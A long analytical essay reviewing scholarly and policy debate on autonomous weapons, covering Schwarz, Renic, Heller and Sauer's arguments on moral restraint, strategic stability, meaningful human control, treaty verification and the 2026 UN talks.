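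Schwarz and her co-author Neil Renic rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people treat a superior's approval as a substitute for their own judgement. Routinisation breaks the killing into small tasks, so nobody is prompted to think about the whole. Dehumanisation removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply, and it can also reduce the killers to parts of a machine.

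Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons. Because the software seems superior, operators of any rank hesitate to challenge its authority. Designers, programmers, commanders and operators each make part of the decision. The target becomes a pattern in the data with a probability attached, and people who match the pattern have no way to show that they are harmless. Renic and Schwarz think this last feature is wrong in itself, even if the missile does the same damage as one that a person fired.

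Their historical cases are very different from one another:

- **The Second Boer War.** British forces swept the country in organised drives, counted the killed, captured and wounded in a weekly "bag", and cleared out civilians as well as guerrillas.
- **The Nazi camps.** The SS sorted prisoners into categories and marked each person's uniform with a coloured triangle.
- **Vietnam.** Under Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, the Pentagon measured success by the number of enemy dead, and American troops could treat almost any villager as a suspect.
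- **The US drone campaign.** Standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. President Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

Schwarz and her co-author say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide, and that systems in war are often harmless or useful. The law of war is itself a system of fixed rules. They want to compare only the processes, but the first two cases give them little support. British commanders and the SS used their methods of classification to carry out policies against whole populations. These cases show what an organisation can do once its leaders have chosen such an aim, but not that the methods lead people to choose it.

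Vietnam is a better comparison, because counting bodies there seems to have changed how people behaved. But Arkin lists pressure for a high body count among the human causes of atrocity, and he could reply that the prospect of promotion would not influence a robot. Renic and Schwarz could answer that it could still influence the officers who set the robot's targets.

The drone campaign is the closest case, and it complicates their argument. They concede in a note that the dehumanisation happened mainly among policymakers. Many accounts of the crews describe a strange intimacy with the people they watched, and considerable psychological strain. If that is right, the people nearest the killing remained troubled by it while those further away became comfortable. An autonomous weapon would remove the crew but leave the officials. This would be a good reason to worry about such weapons, but it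 is not quite their reason, since the operators seem to have kept more of their moral sense than the theory predicts.

### Heller's objection and the reply

Heller accuses critics of imagining an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and keeps fear under control. To show that real people fall short of this, he describes experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which participants had a moment to decide whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from phones equally well in both cases, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. American military cadets made similar errors after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In a 1993 study, trained naval officers assessed the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute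 simulations. They gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions, and the experienced officers did no better than the trainees.

Heller then quotes Schwarz's 2021 passage on automation bias at length as evidence that human control over these weapons will fail. Both consider the operator a poor safeguard, but Schwarz concludes that armed forces should not kill in this way, while Heller concludes that they should remove the operator. In his view, people still decide whom to kill because they choose the kinds of target beforehand, and they choose better in "the cooler moments before combat begins" than under fire.

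In 2024 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published an online response by Schwarz and Renic. They argued that the law of war assumes flawed human beings who can still understand what it means to kill someone, and that choosing a category of target in advance differs from deciding to kill a particular person. They said critics could make this objection without thinking well of soldiers. They also accused Heller of examining human failings closely while trusting the machines without similar scrutiny.

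Schwarz and Renic were right about this last point. Heller had supported his claims about machine vision with a company's own figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and with a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither is much evidence of how machine vision would perform on a battlefield with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. But they underestimated the technology when they wrote that AI was valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, which is plainly untrue of the general-purpose models of 2026.

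Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that he had never asked for perfect machines. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He thought this might happen fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He then asked whether his critics would change their minds if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians. If they would, the dispute is about evidence, and if they wouldn't, they are willing to accept more civilian deaths to keep a human in the decision.

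Schwarz and Renic never quite answer this. In one place they call the comparison between people and machines unproductive, and in another they argue that machines will do worse. Heller's logic is stronger here, but Schwarz and Renic are in a stronger position on the evidence, because his view rests on a prediction that hardly anyone has tested. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, acknowledged that systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons was "completely absent". Maven's disappointing early record in Somalia, which Shabibi (2026) analysed in *Maven's dawn*, doesn't settle how a fully autonomous weapon would perform, because the software only advised people.

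Schwarz would have a stronger argument if it did not depend on whether soldiers or machines make fewer mistakes. The law of war permits a great deal of killing, but a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy who poses no immediate danger may also decide not to. A machine that applied the rules perfectly would have no such reluctance, and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that strict compliance by machines could clash with the law's humanitarian spirit. Heller accepts that the law authorises as much violence as it restrains, but replies that sparing a lawful target can also have bad consequences, and that soldiers feel anger and fear as well as compassion. That may be so, but his test measures how well a weapon obeys the law, so it would not count the people whom a reluctant soldier would have spared.

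### Calculation, investors and the wars of 2025 and 2026

Schwarz's 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics* returns to the theme of *Death Machines*. Its main example is the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. She thinks such puzzles have taught people to treat ethics as a calculation with fixed options and a correct output. Armed forces do something similar when they estimate how many civilians an attack may kill and compare that number with a permitted level. Engineers can build such a calculation into a machine, an idea she had already criticised in a 2024 chapter, "Trolleyology: Algorithmic Ethics for Killer Robots". In her view, the calculation leaves out the experience of being answerable to other people for what one has done, and she wants those who decide to kill to keep finding it difficult.

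In the essay, Schwarz is too critical of counting civilians and expected deaths. An officer who asks how many civilians live in a building is not treating them as objects, and a strict limit on expected deaths may save more of them than an officer's moral unease. Schwarz recommends restricting the use of force as much as possible and training people to see human beings on the screen, but she doesn't say how an officer should choose between two attacks that would both kill civilians.

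She is more persuasive about the companies. She reports that at an AI exhibition in Washington in 2024, the head of a targeting software firm said the real peace activists were people like himself. Schwarz argues that the technology industry's habit of releasing products early and fixing them after they fail is spreading to weapons. Palantir's changes to Maven are one example, and Schwarz and Renic object that people die while such improvements are being made.

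Investors add to the pressure. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI: Seek and Destroy*, describe private capital and NATO money going to European defence start-ups such as Helsing and ICEYE, as investors abandon their reluctance to fund weapons. A start-up that depends on venture capital has to grow quickly, which gives it a motive to promise a lot and to sell weapons before testing is finished. This is a good reason to distrust its accuracy figures, though it doesn't prove that its weapons are worse than those of older arms makers. Heller agrees that states must not leave the legal review of a weapon to the company that sells it.

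Schwarz wrote in the essay that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had sped up the development of such weapons, and that the law seemed unable to curb the worst excesses of either war. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

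Heller would say that people made this decision when they chose fuel canisters as the target, and are responsible for it. Schwarz would point out that none of them had to think about the three people on the street. The immediate cause seems to have been a navigation error, which a human pilot might also have made. But a pilot who saw people running could have tried to turn away, whereas the operators had no control over the drone by then.

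## Why does Frank Sauer think autonomous weapons endanger peace, and how would he regulate them?

Frank Sauer, the Munich political scientist who led the Böll task force, studied nuclear weapons before he turned to autonomous ones. His 2015 book *Atomic Anxiety* is about why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. He has mostly worried that autonomous weapons could start a war nobody wanted, unlike Schwarz, who worries about what automated killing does to the people who take part in it.

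Sauer developed this argument with ICRAC co-founder Jürgen Altmann in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), which takes its framework from the Cold War. Strategic stability exists when rivals have little incentive to race for new arms or to strike first in a crisis. A new weapon can upset it by setting off an arms race, in which each side's deployment leads the other to deploy more. It can also give a government in a crisis a reason to attack before it has had time to gather reliable information.

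### An arms race in software

Autonomy in weapons is mostly software, which people can copy at almost no cost or steal over a network. Much of the hardware is civilian, and the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer thought that a second-tier military could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire at anything matching a simple pattern, if it did not care much about reliability or the law. A country that wants nuclear weapons, by contrast, needs ores, centrifuges and a large state programme, and other countries can try to cut off its supplies.

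The motive for doing so is speed, because a weapon that waits for a human will tend to lose to one that does not. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. Every government can reason this way, so an arms race could begin even if all of them would prefer to avoid one.

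Armed drones give some idea of how fast the technology might spread. Altmann and Sauer counted two countries with such drones in 2001 and ten in 2016. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) reported 38 countries and several armed groups. The figures are probably not comparable, because the think tank that supplied them had begun to include countries that were only developing armed drones.

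### Why a false alarm could start a war

Suppose two hostile states deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a political crisis. The software has to respond to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, since the side that waits may lose its weapons. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other fires back. Neither state could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because rivals do not rehearse together or share their software.

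Warning systems also raised false alarms during the Cold War, reporting nuclear attacks because sunlight had reflected off clouds or somebody had loaded a training tape by accident. But people had time to check, because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. If two swarms can exchange fire within a second, people won't have time to check whether an alarm is false.

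Sauer later added the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite reported several American missile launches. Petrov judged that the alarm was false, partly from a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system. (Sauer places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which actually took place some weeks later.)

Commercial software already gets into runaway exchanges. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was more serious. High-speed trading programs helped send American share prices plunging, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and stopped the slide.

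A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, but no authority can do the same to the weapons of two hostile states. A state that programs its own weapons to pause lets its enemy shoot first.

Software errors add to the danger. Sauer cited a best-case industry rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, at which a weapon with five million lines would contain 500 to 2,500 errors. He also pointed to a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the machines used force when the players had not intended any.

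### Surprise attacks and nuclear forces

Altmann and Sauer expected deliberate attacks to become more tempting too. A government that sends machines risks none of its own soldiers, which matters especially in a democracy. The machines may also be cheap. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, a type it hoped to 3D-print in large batches. A swarm can attack from many directions at once and overwhelm the defence. Each small drone could carry a few hundred grams at most, but that might be enough to assassinate a leader or disable an antenna.

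Nuclear forces are the most worrying target. Swarms might search for mobile missile launchers or damage the sensors that warn of an attack. The US Navy was testing Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to follow submarines, including those that carry missiles for nuclear retaliation. A government that merely fears losing these weapons already has a reason to use them early. Sauer did not think that Perdix or Sea Hunter would upset the nuclear balance on their own, and he acknowledged that experts disagree about whether submarines will become easy to find.

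Altmann and Sauer conceded that their escalation mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides. Other scholars are less sure whether such weapons would help or harm stability. Michael Horowitz, a defender of the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, examined the same dangers in a 2019 article but gave much more weight to how little anyone knew about future military AI. Paul Scharre has pointed out that autonomous weapons might destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces their own reason to keep people in charge. Horowitz, Scharre and a colleague have also suggested that AI could reduce nuclear false alarms by helping people interpret warnings.

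The 2017 argument also has an internal tension. If drones are cheap and disposable, losing a swarm is no disaster, so the pressure to fire first should be weaker than it was with nuclear missiles. The danger seems greatest where a swarm threatens something the other side cannot do without.

### Evidence from recent wars

The prediction that the weapons would spread has been fairly accurate. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that autonomous weapons, drones in particular, are increasingly used in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Activists cited by ABC News, however, say that drones that can choose and strike targets independently have appeared in a few places, but not yet on a large scale.

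These wars provide much less evidence about crises. People started them for their own reasons, so they cannot show whether opposing machines would turn a tense peace into fighting. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia were looking for fuel canisters, not reacting to a Ukrainian swarm. A real test would require a crisis between two well-armed rivals, which nobody should want. The case for this mechanism therefore rests on analogies, a war game and reasoning about incentives. That is enough to take it seriously, but Altmann and Sauer overstated the case when they wrote that autonomous weapons were "bound to" have these effects.

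### From a ban to a duty of control

In 2016 Sauer called for a ban in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, and in 2017 he and Altmann wanted a binding treaty against deploying or using autonomous weapons. They also considered three weaker options. They thought a moratorium would be too easy to break and a voluntary code of conduct would do nothing for stability. The third option was an agreement among the major powers to keep swarms apart and away from nuclear weapons, but Altmann and Sauer doubted that any state would give up so much military capability. This is an odd reason to prefer a ban, which would require the same states to give up even more.

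By 2021 Sauer preferred the word "regulation" and considered the long effort to define autonomous weapons "misconceived from the very beginning". Negotiators can define a landmine and then prohibit it, but armed forces can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon and may spread the components over several vehicles and computers.

His alternative begins with the targeting cycle, in which an attacker finds, fixes, tracks, selects and engages a target and then assesses the effect. At each step, one can ask whether a person or a machine does the work. A drone that flies itself between waypoints automates part of the finding. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and attacks radar transmitters, does everything up to the attack without human supervision. Sauer wanted the law to require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, especially in selecting and engaging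 targets.

Under this approach he no longer needed to separate "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones. In 2017 he and Altmann had used that distinction to set aside defensive guns, and had written that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. In 2021 he counted Phalanx, which had been in service for decades, as a weapon with autonomy in its critical functions. His proposals changed less than his vocabulary, though. In the 2017 paper, he and Altmann had already described a ban as a rule against a military practice and discussed a treaty requiring human control over target selection and attack.

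The amount of human control required would depend on the situation. Sauer's first example is a frigate whose defence system fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles. If the crew switches the system to autonomous mode for short periods on the open sea, he considers it under human control even though it selects and engages targets by itself. In his second example, a tank with an AI-assisted gun in a city, a person who understands the surroundings well enough to make an informed decision must trigger every shell. States would therefore bargain over situations, whereas Gubrud had expected them to bargain over a list of permitted weapons.

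### How much control is enough?

A rule that varies with the situation needs a lot of detail, or each government will interpret it in its own favour. Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to supply that detail in 2019 in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. Both had served with Sauer on the Böll task force. They argued that human control should prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, make somebody accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They adapted Noel Sharkey's scale of human control and proposed where each level would be acceptable.

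| Level | What the human does | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere (default) |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Everywhere (default) |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | Planned attacks on known targets; places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
| 4 | Supervises, and can stop an attack | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
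| 5 | Nothing after activation | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default as an "if-then" rule based on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. The ability to loiter, learn or swarm would always be a reason for stricter control. Sauer's frigate would fit level four and his tank gun level one or two. LRASM, the anti-ship missile that Gubrud wanted to ban, would be at level five when it searches for targets without contact with its operators. The scheme is stricter than the Böll report, which had accepted level three more generally.

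Schwarz would ask whether the person at level two or three really decides anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to train operators not to defer to machines, and to require software that can explain its suggestions in terms the operators understand. They acknowledged that deep neural networks, the technology behind modern image recognition, mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons without this ability are incompatible with meaningful human control. Governments that applied this condition strictly would probably have to give up most AI targeting, including systems that only suggest targets.

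### The argument from human dignity

Sauer has another reason for regulation, which he developed with the political scientist Elvira Rosert in 2019 and restated in 2021. An algorithm that decides to kill someone reduces that person to a data point, and the machine doesn't understand what a death means. Sauer thinks the least we owe people we kill in war is to recognise them as human and let the decision weigh on our conscience. The argument covers soldiers as well as civilians, and it would still apply if the machines never made mistakes.

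Critics reply that dignity has no agreed definition. Sauer points out that the law of war also relies on terms that are hard to define, such as "civilian". As a precedent, he cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court found that the law treated the passengers as mere instruments. But those passengers were innocent, whereas the law of war allows a state to kill enemy soldiers. A gunner who kills a soldier with an artillery shell usually has not thought about him as a person either.

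Dignity is also useful for campaigning. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer compared the strategy of Stop Killer Robots with those of earlier disarmament campaigns. Sauer drew on this work in his 2021 article to explain why the earlier approach would not work for autonomous weapons. Landmines and cluster munitions were definite objects with partial substitutes, and blinding lasers were a minor capability, but armed forces expect autonomy to be useful almost everywhere. He therefore thought that public pressure would have to create the political will. In the campaign's own surveys, opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, and moral objections were more common than legal or strategic ones. Opposition was 60% in Russia, but its government still became one of the strongest opponents of a treaty.

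Sauer's two arguments support slightly different laws. His argument from dignity supports a ban on machines choosing people as targets. His argument from stability is about speed, and two swarms that attacked only each other could still start a war. In 2021 Sauer accepted that automatic missile defences may speed up combat, but he would allow them because they raise no humanitarian concern. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also leave much of the danger he described in 2017 unaddressed.

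### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see autonomy, which may be no more than a checkbox on an operator's screen. Altmann and Sauer assumed that no state would let outsiders examine its weapons software, and that a state could in any case change it minutes after an inspection. They therefore turned to an idea from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, which was to check after an attack whether a human had ordered it. The scheme would work like this:

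1. The operator's console records what the operator saw and did just before the attack. The operator and the commander identify themselves with physical keys.
2. The state keeps the record. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose design is public, stores the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the record. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the hash.
3. The console sends the code and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The order must have come before the shot.
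4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics.
5. If another state alleges an illegal attack, the accused state produces its record and the inspectors compare it with the hash.

The hash shows that nobody has changed the record, but it cannot show that the record was true to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator who approved a target every few seconds without thinking would also leave a perfect set of records. An enemy may also jam the link between the two boxes, and militaries want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when communications are jammed.

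States could also hide weapons or prepare secret software for declared ones. Gubrud and Altmann replied that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. This is more convincing for large weapons than for small drones that need only a software update. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger ones. The 2017 argument is most worrying for strategic weapons, and an inquiry after the event would come too late to stop an accidental war.

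### The talks in 2026

By 2026 the international debate centred on human control, as Sauer had wanted, but governments still had not agreed on what it required. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, wrote that the concept needed a more precise definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini had seen some advantage in its ambiguity, because governments with different views could all support it. In a treaty, however, that ambiguity lets a government claim to comply while doing much as it likes.

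The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, is one attempt to be more specific. Its criteria include understanding the system and being able to predict and monitor it, intervene effectively, and assign responsibility. The paper separately covers swarms and weapons that have lost their data link, which are difficult cases for any standard that relies on a person stepping in.

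Germany's position has moved away from the advice Sauer's task force gave it in 2018. According to Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, the government now considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and has been pressing for more leeway internationally.

Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the United States and Russia pushed late into the night for softer wording in the expert group's September report, although the report is not binding. The United States particularly wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. The director of Stop Killer Robots said the last hours had greatly weakened three years of work.

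The review conference in November followed a similar course. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. A clear majority of states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the final morning, they were proposing only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions, which the UN secretary-general had asked for, were gone. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while Schwarz called it a "damp squib".

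Sauer foresaw much of this. In 2021 he expected the CCW to produce at most a political declaration or a catalogue of best practices, and he thought the talks might collapse. He proposed that states first agree on language about human control, then study particular weapons and situations together, and then write graded rules. If the CCW could not make those rules binding, another forum might have to, though he thought it too early to say which. Løvold now argues that states serious about a treaty must go elsewhere. Sauer was too hopeful about public pressure, which he expected to give governments a strong incentive to produce results by the end of 2021. Five years after that deadline, governments have a working description of the weapons in the functional terms he recommended, but no binding duty to keep them under human control.
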